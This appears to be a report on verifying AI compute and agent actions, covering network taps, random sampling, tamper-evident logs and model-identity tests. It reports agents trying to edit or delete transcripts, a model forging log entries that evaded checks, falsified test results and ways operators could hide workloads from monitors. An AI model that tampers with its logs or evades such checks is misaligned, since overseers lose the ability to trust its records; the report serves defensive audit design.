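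Adding suppliers is less risky for taps than for enclaves, because B can see everything each tap sends out. The isolated clusters are more dangerous for B because F's cluster handles customers' data and model weights, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits there could matter. But the three clusters might fill only three server racks, which are much easier to guard than a data centre.

### What 3,000 random checks can show

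Suppose a share *f* of the recorded workloads breaks a rule. One random check finds no violation with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent checks all find none with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With *f* = 0.1% and *k* = 3,000, this is about 95%.

| Random checks | Chance of a catch if 1% of workloads break the rule | Chance of a catch if 0.1% do |
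| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

If all 3,000 checks pass, F can say with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the recorded workloads broke the rule. This holds whether there are a million workloads or a billion, because the formula doesn't depend on the total.

Sampling works well for checking the hospital's claim about the model's identity. B would have to substitute a cheaper model often to save money, and if it did so for a tenth of the hospital's requests, 29 checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. Sampling is a poor way to check the claim that a person approved every email. If one email in a million went out without approval, 3,000 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding one. F would do better to compare the complete list of emails with the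 complete list of approvals.

The formula assumes that B can't predict which workloads F will pick and that a check always detects a violation. If the checks detect only half of the violations they examine, the 95% falls to about 78%.

Cankaya's backup plan would replace the isolated computers with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let B prove that a model gave a certain answer without revealing the weights. These proofs take a lot of computation, but proving only a sample of answers makes the total more manageable. Based on a published measurement of 803 GPU-seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. That would take up 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, and a day without a failed proof would rule out a violation rate above 0.028% at 95% confidence. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times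 as much GPU time for a model 100 times larger, but that figure extends a trend from much smaller models.

### Workloads that no tap recorded

These percentages cover only the workloads that the taps recorded. Suppose B serves a million requests with the right model, all recorded by the taps, and another half a million with a cheaper model from a pod without a tap. All of F's 3,000 checks would pass, and F would be right about the recorded workloads, even though a third of all requests went to the wrong model.

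The hospital could expose this trick for its own requests because it has a copy of every answer it received. F could pick answers from the hospital's files and ask B for the hashes that cover them. A state looking for a rival's secret training run has no such copies, so the design has to make unrecorded work hard to hide.

Physical monitoring is meant to stop data from bypassing the taps. People or sensors would continuously watch the building's perimeter, the taps' cabling, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. F's sensors would also listen for suspicious radio signals and sounds from the servers, and could send only an alarm out of the building. Inspectors would examine random samples of the splitters, seals and sensors. Radio and power lines are the fastest routes for smuggling data out, and Cankaya would counter them with jamming and filters. The aim is to keep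 any hidden channel below about a thousand bits a second, which Cankaya considers much more achievable than closing it completely.

Resource accounting compares the work B declares with the work its machines could have done. If a pod could have generated twice as many tokens as B declared, F would want to know what the pod was doing the rest of the time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, suggest using power meters and similar sensors for this. Undeclared work might show up as declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, or as chips that draw more power than those jobs need. The method is imprecise, and they think off-chip checks are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared work.

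Cankaya also suggests testing what is in a machine's memory. F could fill the memory with random data and then request random pieces of it under a deadline. A server takes about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds to read its own memory, but 1 to 2 microseconds to fetch the data from another server. A late answer would suggest that B had moved the data elsewhere to free space for other work. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can use this timing difference to tell one server's memory from another's.

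None of these methods would find a data centre that F doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction. They also describe whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which need little new technology, but how well these work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

### Checks on the chip and off it

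Those three are the last of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues count. The first layer uses security features built into AI chips, and the second and third use network taps and analog sensors, such as power meters, that are separate from the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes a similar distinction between on-chip and off-chip checks and estimates how long some would take to deploy.

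| Option | Main advantage | Main difficulty | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave features already on AI chips | Direct evidence about code and data | Mixed security record, and flaws in the hardware are hard to fix | Available on some leading chips |
| New security features on AI chips | Could be designed for verification | Each side would have to check secret chip designs | Several years before enough new chips are in use, according to Harack and colleagues |
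| Network taps | Operators can add them to existing machines | Distant taps see less, and the closest ones need redesigned hardware | Several months of focused work at best, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Power meters and other sensors | Operators can add them to existing machines | Imprecise measurements | Methods for interpreting the readings still incomplete, according to Baker and colleagues |

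On-chip checks could give F the most precise evidence, because off-chip devices have to infer what a chip did from the outside. The main objections to on-chip checks are about security and cost. A chip that both does the work and produces the evidence has to be fast as well as secure, and chipmakers have commercial reasons to put speed first. If the security features had a hardware flaw, the operator might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues give the example of replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each, which would cost $120 billion.

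Off-chip devices should be far cheaper, but neither Cankaya nor Baker and colleagues give a measured cost for a complete system. Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, with deployment in weeks or months. The most precise version that Baker and colleagues consider might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One per server rack would be easier but less precise. Cankaya's design saves money by tapping only the front-end link, which carries the prompts and answers, and not the much faster links between chips. This tap can't show what happened inside the pod, so the design depends heavily on the re-runs.

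Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months applies to off-chip devices in general and looks optimistic for a full system of taps. Harack and colleagues acknowledge many unanswered questions about how difficult, costly and slow it would be to deploy taps at scale. They also judge that states can't yet verify rules about data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. Cankaya's later draft still lists basic parts that need work, including a device hardwired to strip hidden messages from network traffic. Funding has also been short. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, most of the research problems they list were getting little or no attention. They point to $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one related family of devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider group.

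Cankaya cites hardware prototypes of some parts. Researchers at Rice University built NetWarden, a programmable network switch that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing. For the TrustGuard project, another team built a small device that repeats a processor's arithmetic and blocks any output that fails the check. The device's design is 3,543 lines of hardware code, which Cankaya thinks is short enough to prove mathematically that it works correctly. The company Amodo Design has run early experiments on wiping memory. These projects suggest that the parts can be built, but none tested the combined system against someone trying to cheat it.

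F might want to use enclaves and taps together, but the two can conflict. Current confidential GPUs encrypt their links to each other, and Baker and colleagues note that tapping the traffic between chips is useful only if it is unencrypted or someone shares the key. Harack and colleagues suggest generating a separate key for each workload, which B could reveal for a check without exposing the permanent keys that protect its chips.

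### Who owns the checking hardware

Baker and colleagues argue that hardware needs the most demanding security measures when the auditor distrusts its supplier and the operator also runs it. If F owns the checking hardware, it can buy from suppliers it trusts, run the same test on devices from different makers, and keep B's staff away from the devices. But B then has to worry about its customers' data and A's weights, which end up on F's machines.

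One answer is to divide control of the room, as Baker and colleagues describe. F supplies and operates the computers, while B supervises their use and controls everything that leaves, including staff carrying storage devices. Cankaya puts a version of this inside B's own building, so confidential data never has to leave, even in encrypted form. But every monitored site then needs its own isolated computers, and each is another place where F might extract secrets.

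Harack and colleagues prefer a separate data centre in a neutral country, which both sides would inspect and guard. B would send its data there for checking, and the facility would delete it afterwards. Fewer sites are easier to guard, but B has to let sensitive data out of its building, and the host country could seize the machines. Harack and colleagues say construction could start immediately, but also that such a facility faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

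For the hospital, the version inside B's building looks more practical. F could bring a small cluster, B could keep it off the internet, and the two could agree on what F takes away.

### What the hospital could use

The most useful part of Cankaya's design for a commercial audit is that B commits to its traffic before it knows which requests F will check, so it can't alter only the ones F picks. The sampling arithmetic is also useful, as is withholding the recorded answer during the re-run. Because B and F are not rival states, they could do without radio jamming and could probably accept a tap from an uninvolved manufacturer and a single cluster for the re-runs.

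Random checks deter cheating only if the cheater has enough to lose by getting caught. Cankaya assumes that the cheater wants to stay hidden and will hold back when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. Between states, that loss might be the collapse of the treaty. The hospital's contract with B would have to impose a loss through penalties or a right to leave, and a single hospital may lack the bargaining power to make a large cloud company install taps at all.

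By re-running samples, auditors would verify more about the model than about the assistant as a whole. Harack and colleagues warn that their scheme isn't enough on its own for computations that use outside tools such as the internet. In the hospital's case, a re-run could confirm which email the model asked to send but, like an enclave's signed answer, not what the harness then did.

### Objections to the draft

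Re-running is only useful if an honest computation gives the same result twice. One commenter on the web version of the draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argued that exact replay is much more demanding than the draft implies, because a single unpredictable software component or any update could break it. The commenter expected the burden of preventing this to drive both honest and dishonest operators towards unmonitored hardware.

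Cankaya replied that repeatable results are normal for inference (running a finished model) under fixed conditions. In Cankaya's tests, results were truly unpredictable only when the order of operations depended on which part of the chip finished first. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones and it is harder to design a spot check that needs little computation. Replying to someone else, Cankaya proposed starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. This order seems reasonable for the hospital, since B only serves the model, but it leaves out a central part of the problem for a treaty that limits training.

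False alarms are a more serious difficulty. Step 5 of the evaluation may use AI systems to judge whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose, and these systems make mistakes. Commenters feared that frequent false alarms would lead the auditor to ignore alarms, which would let a cheater go unnoticed. If 0.1% of honest workloads set off a false alarm, 3,000 checks would produce about three. If another 0.1% of workloads broke the rules and every sampled violation set off an alarm, F would see about six. But an honest operator would also get six or more about one time in twelve, so six alarms would be weak grounds for F to accuse B.

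Cankaya acknowledges in the draft that a mismatch might come from cheating, a software mistake or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. Cankaya proposes first testing the system for typical false alarms, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by attributing the mismatch to error or malice. The draft does not specify the procedure. F could investigate mismatches more easily for the identity claim, because it could repeat a failed re-run on other machines to rule out a fault in its own equipment. But a fault in B's machine when it served the request would still produce a mismatch on every re-run, so F would have to compare B's mismatch rate with the rate in honest tests.

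The draft also depends on guards and inspectors for years, because Cankaya doubts that any seal or sensor alone will reliably reveal tampering by a highly capable adversary in the near future. As with enclaves, B's own guards wouldn't be enough. Cankaya hasn't yet worked out how to install the taps securely or power them. Harack and colleagues point out that AI chips often fail and that an inspector might have to be present for every repair. They don't know how much this would slow down a data centre.

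Another commenter asked whether the scheme would forbid training one model across several data centres. Cankaya suggested treating each data centre as an island and having the auditor randomly sample the links between them. Cankaya also expected larger data centres to reduce the need for such training. When someone objected that a government could secretly build a data centre, Cankaya agreed that the design doesn't address this and said the solutions were more political than technical.

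One commenter pointed out that the draft treats only people as possible cheaters. A model pursuing its own aims could do harm through permitted channels while B followed every rule. The hashes would still match, and the re-run would reproduce the output exactly. The threat of discovery might not deter such a model either, since it may not care what happens afterward.

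## Logs of an agent's actions: proofs and tests of what they show

Re-running a request can't show F whether a doctor approved an email, or whether the harness sent what the doctor approved. To check these things, F needs logs of what people and software did, and has to know who wrote each log.

### Three records of one month's email

Zhao and colleagues test their narrowed claim about email approvals on records they made up for teaching. The claim covers the external emails with attachments that a firm's agent sent in March 2026. Each email needs a grant, approved before it was sent, that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash.

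Three records bear on this claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs every delivery. One email that broke the policy contradicts the claim, but if the violation is a missing grant, the authorization server's log must be complete for that period. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every email in scope and that each one followed the policy. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, the auditor can't determine whether it is true.

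| Email | What the records hold | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tx-19 | The agent's log names a grant. The server logged a user's approval of it for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered a matching email four seconds later. | Follows the policy |
| tx-23 | The agent's log has a click in its own chat window and names no grant. The gateway delivered the email. The server's log is complete and holds no grant for it. | Breaks the policy |
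| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant. The server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account. The agent's log has no entry for it, although the log's signature and hash chain verify. The server holds no matching grant. | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim for the whole month. Even without that email, the auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant before the claim was supported. The agent's settings include an approval step, but they can't replace this check because they don't record which emails were sent.

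The approval for tx-31 may well have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues treat the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. But tx-23 and tx-31 differ mainly in what the auditor knows about the server's log. If the migration had silently dropped one grant, tx-31's problem would have looked exactly like tx-23's, and the auditor would have wrongly accused the firm. The worked case assumes that the server's log is complete. F would have to check this, for example by asking the identity team to number its grants so that a gap would show.

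The rewritten claim is also narrower than the firm's public one. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Batch approval seems reasonable, since doctors who have to confirm every message may stop reading them. Leaving out emails without attachments wouldn't suit a hospital, because the text of an email can reveal a diagnosis. F would want the grant to cover that text too.

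### Two histories that leave the same log

The fourth email in the table was missing from a log that verified perfectly. Zhao and colleagues prove that no signature or hash chain can rule this out, using a model with three main assumptions:

- The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes and may sign its own log. It may leave out an action but never records one that it didn't take.
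- Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record what passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- When an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose rule F reads only the agent's log, which lists emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two emails and the claim is true. In another, it also sent email *c* without a grant and never logged it, so the claim is false.

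The log is identical in both histories, so any rule based only on this log must give the same verdict for both. If such a rule is sound, it can only return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints (commitments to the log that someone else holds) don't change this, because they cover only the entries, and the entries are the same.

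The conclusion would hardly surprise auditors, but the proof is useful because it shows that F needs an independent record, such as the gateway's log, that would be different if *c* had happened.

For the same reason, when a doctor approves an email, the server has to log the recipient and the content she approved. If it logged only that she approved "an email", the log would be the same whether she had agreed to write to the specialist or to a newspaper.

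The first assumption is unrealistic, since a dishonest harness could also invent entries. But allowing for this would only add histories that fit the same log, so the negative results would still hold. The assumption about independent writers matters more in practice, because the proof gives F no way to detect emails that bypass the gateway. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested their method on logs with known violations.

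### A hash chain over false entries

The impossibility proof concerns omissions, but a harness can also record things that never happened. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested both on aider, a coding assistant. They gave aider's harness a hash chain over its own log, then made it write a false log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a second log that the researchers kept outside the harness exposed every false record.

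The first result was predictable, since the harness computed the hashes after it had decided what to write. The second isn't a good estimate of how often an outside log would catch a real cheat. Dai and colleagues call this their easiest test because they knew in advance what was false.

The outside log, called a ledger, records events at two points that a harness can't avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply. Other software logs every process that the harness starts and every file that it changes. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's own log. The harness omitted any event that appears only in the ledger, and it invented or altered any event that appears only in its own log.

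In harder tests, the program had to examine one unfamiliar record at a time, as an auditor would:

| Test | Altered records detected | Unaltered records wrongly flagged as containing inventions or changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five record formats, with some exceptions added after the researchers had seen the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 without the later exceptions |
| Three harnesses, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
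| Two more harnesses, under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The exceptions cover text that a harness may legitimately write itself, such as an error message. The jump from 1 to 37 false alarms shows how much the results depend on getting these exceptions right, so the tests with fixed rules are better evidence.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. It never succeeded with newly written text, but all 35 of its attempts to reuse a genuine sentence from the same record got through. A one-line fix that counted each genuine sentence only once stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. The fixed version also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

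Carefully reading the harness's log is a poor substitute for comparing it with another record. Twenty volunteers read altered and unaltered records, with three volunteers per record. A majority of each record's readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. The AI model that best told the two apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. A well-made omission leaves no gap that someone reading only the harness's log could see.

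Omissions also happen without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs of the unmodified software, 19 logs were missing calls that the model had made, which Dai and colleagues noticed only because of their ledger.

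The hardest case is a harness that gives the model false information as well. In a further test, software changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the harness's log received it, so the record of the model's traffic also showed the false pass. The process log still showed the failure in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change. For the hospital, this means that F needs both a copy of the prompts and answers and the gateway's record of what left the building.

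The experiments used only five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes. They also relied on the honesty of whoever ran the test environment, since that party held the ledger. To check this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. The hospital could use B's request log in the same way, if B keeps one and F gets it directly from B.

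Few agent frameworks seem to offer anything similar. Dai and colleagues examined 16 and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that runs the agent. A language model made these judgements from the source code. A second model agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave the other partial credit, but still found no such record there. People checked a sample of the audit's other findings, but not this one.

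### Who writes the log in systems that exist

Several research groups have built logging systems for agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes one that records tool calls on the agent's own machine and publishes hashes of the log. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves the log to a gateway on another machine, and the gateway also allows or blocks each call. The open-source logger by Ojewale and colleagues takes its entries from an organisation's own software.

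| System | Who writes the log | Who holds a checkpoint | Reported overhead | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder | Software on the agent's machine | A public blockchain | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Actions that never reach the recorder |
| Kodathala's gateway | The gateway, on a separate machine | Nobody, unless its owner deposits the latest hash elsewhere | At most 0.03 milliseconds per decision | Tools that don't go through the gateway |
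| Ojewale and colleagues' logger | The organisation's training, serving and approval software | Nobody, though they suggest outside timestamping | No measurement | Events that the organisation's software doesn't submit |
| Dai and colleagues' ledger | Software outside the harness | A public timestamping service | A ledger 1.08 times the size of the records, or 2.78 times as stored | The content of a run's last tool result |

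Speed is not an obstacle in any system where it has been measured. Model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so a delay of a fraction of a millisecond makes no practical difference. His figure looks low for a step that he says includes two encrypted database writes, and it may cover only the policy check. The recorder took 48 microseconds in total to write an entry, compared with about 20 for an ordinary, unprotected log.

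Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain with Merkle trees. After every 100 events, it publishes one hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company can rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten places in a log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry, while the full system detected every change. Only the published hashes exposed a forked log, in which the keeper shows different versions to different people. The researchers estimated a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain.

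The blockchain is meant for organisations that haven't agreed on who should hold the checkpoints. The hospital already has F for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor.

They also say that completeness is not a goal of their design. An action that bypasses the recorder won't appear in the log. An intruder who takes over the agent's machine can write false entries from then on, and may be able to change recent entries whose hash isn't yet on the blockchain. The intruder may be the agent itself. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, cites investigators who found that agents in the 2026 Hugging Face incident had tried to edit or delete transcripts.

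Kodathala's gateway protects better against this, because the agent has no credentials for the machine that holds the log. The agent can still easily bypass the gateway if the harness keeps its own tools. In tests with two harnesses, the model used their built-in tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The strongest of Kodathala's three remedies is to keep all passwords on the gateway, which uses them only after approving a call. If the hospital did this with its mail password, the assistant could not send email by another route, and F would have much better grounds to treat the gateway's log as complete.

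The gateway's evidence of approval is weaker. Each message from a user carries a code made with a secret key, and each tool call must refer to the user's latest message. But the gateway holds a copy of the key, so whoever runs it could forge a doctor's message. Kodathala acknowledges that the log therefore proves little to an outsider who distrusts the gateway's owner, and that signatures with private keys would fix this. Even a genuine code confirms only what the doctor typed. If she asked the assistant to "send the report" and it chose the wrong clinic, the log would show a valid message followed by a permitted call. F would still require a grant that names the recipient.

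With Ojewale and colleagues' logger, people use a command-line tool to record decisions such as approving a model version for release or waiving a safety requirement. The logger adds these entries to the same chain as the technical ones. This could help F find out who authorised the assistant's current version, but recording approvals of individual emails would require a separate system.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest closing the remaining gap by running the tool gateway in an enclave. F could then use attestation to check that neither B nor the hospital had replaced the gateway with a version that skips entries. They leave this to future work. It would also bring back the dependence on chipmakers and on whoever guards the machine.

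### Intact records of only part of the subject

Even an honest, independent writer may record less than F assumes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives an example from Certisyn, a company that sells verification services. Certisyn repeatedly read 3,413 public web addresses and hashed what they returned. It excluded 82 of them (2.4%) because its software might have read only part of the content.

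At 74 of those addresses, the software had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it would read. At the other eight, it had cut off compressed data at the same limit, and the data then expanded beyond it. A hash of a cut-off page is valid, but it is evidence only about the first part of the page, even if Certisyn signs it, timestamps it or produces it inside an enclave.

These are a vendor's own figures about web pages, so they don't measure how often agents' logs are incomplete. But the same fault could easily affect the hospital. A gateway might hash only the first few megabytes of a large scan, or an export of the grant log might stop at 10,000 rows. If the missing rows included the approval for an email, F would find a violation that never happened.

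Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to include a declaration of whether the observation finished, which set of items it came from, and what its writer left out and why. If a record lacks this declaration, nobody should draw conclusions from it about anything beyond what was observed. This would catch accidents like Certisyn's. A dishonest writer could still make a false declaration, so F would also need to compare the record with someone else's.

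### Standards still in draft

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but doesn't specify which records would show whether a given claim is true. Standards might do so, but several were still in draft in September 2026. Zhao and colleagues list an international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, as close to final, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, as awaiting approval.

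An Internet Engineering Task Force working group has a draft called AIMS, which covers how agents prove their identity and get permission to act. It requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to contain at least seven listed fields. One field is the action the agent requested, but none covers details such as an email's recipient. A hospital that logged only these seven fields could meet the minimum and still be unable to show that a doctor had approved where an email went. Zhao and colleagues propose adding such details to the list. They also want standards to call for each organisation to name a second writer for every important type of action.

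Another draft submitted to the same body defines a file format for agents' audit logs, with a hash chain and optional signatures. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the format has no outside anchoring, so whoever keeps the log could rewrite all of it.

None of these internet drafts is binding. *Testimony Record* (Clifford, 2026), one of the drafts, carries the standard notice that a draft is valid for at most six months and should be cited only as "work in progress". A supplier that advertises compliance with a draft is therefore promising little, and F should ask which version it means.

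### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

A hospital may have to delete a patient's data when a retention period ends, which is hard to do if the data is in a log that nobody can change. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, and the hospital couldn't remove a patient's name from a public blockchain at all.

The usual solution is to put only hashes in the chain and store the encrypted contents elsewhere. Kodathala's gateway erases the encrypted contents when the retention period ends but keeps the entry, including its hash and the decision to allow or deny the call. The chain can still be verified, and the gateway logs the erasure as a new event.

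Agent Flight Recorder could make the contents unreadable by destroying the encryption keys. It derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. This lets the hospital give F the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the others. But it makes erasure harder, because anyone with the batch key can recreate an event's key after the hospital has deleted it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the hospital must destroy or replace the batch key. By the same reasoning, it would also have to destroy or replace the master secret, which can recreate the batch key.

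It is uncertain whether this counts as deletion under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can still identify someone. A time and the name of a tool may be enough to link an entry to an appointment. If the hospital had added a random number before hashing, to stop anyone guessing a short message from its hash, it would have to delete that number too.

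Another approach is to record less. Brömme would anchor high-impact events individually and keep routine ones in local storage with periodic batch hashes. Ghanem and Al-Bander would make records tamper-evident only if an audit depends on them. To support a claim about every outside email, though, the hospital has to record every one. It could limit each record to a few fields, such as the recipient, the hash of the content, the time and the grant.

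Deletion also limits how long F can wait to compare the three logs. Once the hospital has erased the contents, F can confirm that the gateway allowed an email at 09:16, but may no longer be able to tell who received it or whether the doctor approved that recipient. By the following year, F might be unable to tell that an email contradicted the claim, even if it could have done so in April. F should therefore compare the logs every month, while the details still exist, and keep the signed result after the hospital deletes the rest.

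## Experiments on proving which model produced an output

Logs of emails and approvals can't show whether the hospital is right that the model in service is the one A evaluated. If B served the hospital from an enclave, the chip could sign each answer together with the model's hash. Without an enclave, F has only a prompt and an answer from which to determine whether A's weights produced that answer. F could run the weights on the same prompt and compare the results, but an honest operator will often fail this check.

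### Why identical weights give different answers

Computers store each number to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, adds that to 1,000, and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. A large model does billions of additions for every token, and a GPU splits them among many small units that work in parallel.

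The order depends on both hardware and software, as Cankaya explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). The chip's circuits fix the order within the smallest blocks of a calculation, and these blocks differ between generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The software then combines the blocks in a way that depends on the size of the tables it multiplies, which grows with the batch size. The doctor's request could therefore produce slightly different numbers at nine in the morning, when B's server is handling 40 requests at once, than at midnight, when it is handling three.

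Most of these differences are too small to matter. But when two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though it always picked the highest-scoring token.

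An auditor who required identical answers would wrongly accuse honest operators, because rounding can change a model's output. But if the auditor allowed for differences, an operator could run a cheaper quantized copy of the model and blame its errors on rounding, since the copy also picks the same token most of the time.

Operators could remove the variation by using software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to Cankaya, one early version reduced throughput by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the software behind its V4 model. But F can't count on every operator using such software, so most of the methods below have to work with ordinary servers.

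### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Most services choose each token partly at random, which makes answers vary much more than rounding does. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. The method that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference") removes this randomness by giving the seed to the auditor:

1. B and F agree on the model, its precision, the sampling settings and the seed.
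2. B answers the request as usual. For each possible next token, the server adds a random number to the model's score, and it picks the token with the highest total.
3. F feeds the prompt and B's finished answer through its own trusted copy of the model in one pass. This gives the scores at every position at once, and processes tokens three to five times faster than writing the answer.
4. F adds the same random numbers and finds the token that its own copy would have picked at each position.
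5. If F's token matches B's, that position scores zero. Otherwise, the position's score is the gap between the two tokens' totals.
6. F averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with runs it knows to be honest.

In step 3, F's copy always continues from B's text, so one changed word doesn't make the rest of the comparison useless. The gap in step 5 helps distinguish rounding from more serious problems. If F's copy gives "Tuesday" a total of 7.31 and "Wednesday" 7.30, rounding could easily explain why B's letter has "Wednesday", but it would be a poor explanation for a word with a total of 4.9.

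Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. They ran each model in nine setups and collected about a million tokens per setup. Five setups were honest and differed only in the GPUs or serving software. The other four used 4-bit weights, a less precise cache (the model's stored calculations for earlier tokens), the wrong seed, or slightly more random sampling than agreed.

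More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The researchers measured detection by AUC, calculated only for thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate honest and dishonest batches perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. The method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. Detecting the less precise cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

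Token-DiFR also withstood a simple attack. An auditor without the seed can still check how likely its own copy was to write B's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the randomness of a quantized model until its average likelihood matched the real model's. The likelihood check then performed near chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

Token-DiFR did worse with the 30-billion-parameter model, whose honest runs varied more between GPU types. When the honest baseline included several GPU types, Token-DiFR's standard score could not reliably detect the slightly more random sampling, and it missed a simulated bug that picked one token in a hundred at random from the two most likely. The likelihood check detected both. Token-DiFR also detected both when the researchers gave more weight to rare large gaps, or when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider.

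With that model, one honest serving program produced gaps about as large as those from the less precise cache, so the researchers left it out of the main honest baseline. F would face the same decision. The hospital's contract would have to specify which differences in precision and software are acceptable, because no statistical test can determine that.

Token-DiFR is better suited to testing a service than a single letter. After a minor change to the setup, over 95% of tokens often still match, so F needs many answers to detect the change. B also has to use the agreed seed. Without it, the likelihood check needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect changes such as quantization. For an open model, F can avoid relying on the seed by asking for answers without random sampling, which most services allow.

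F always needs A's weights, and A may refuse to hand them over. A could re-run the samples itself, since it also has an interest in B serving the right model. That would catch B if B alone cheated, but it wouldn't catch A if A had sent B different weights from the ones A evaluated. F would still need to compare the hash of the weights used in the re-run with the hash A published at the time of the evaluation.

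### Matching every bit

Cankaya argues that auditors don't have to tolerate rounding differences, because they can reproduce the rounding errors if the operator records the conditions of the original run. The experiments ran two common serving programs on rented NVIDIA GPUs, without changing the programs or turning on their slower repeatable modes.

Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when Cankaya fixed the settings that B would record in the data-centre design, including the batch size. Two separate cards of the same type also gave matching results, and the content of the other requests in a batch made no difference. However, an update between major versions of NVIDIA's software changed the model's internal numbers by 1% to 5%, so the comparison would be spoiled if B recorded the software version too vaguely.

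This is consistent with the 80 different texts, because the batch size on a busy server changes constantly. Cankaya found truly unpredictable results only in some models with integer-quantized weights, and switching to another standard routine fixed the problem in one of them.

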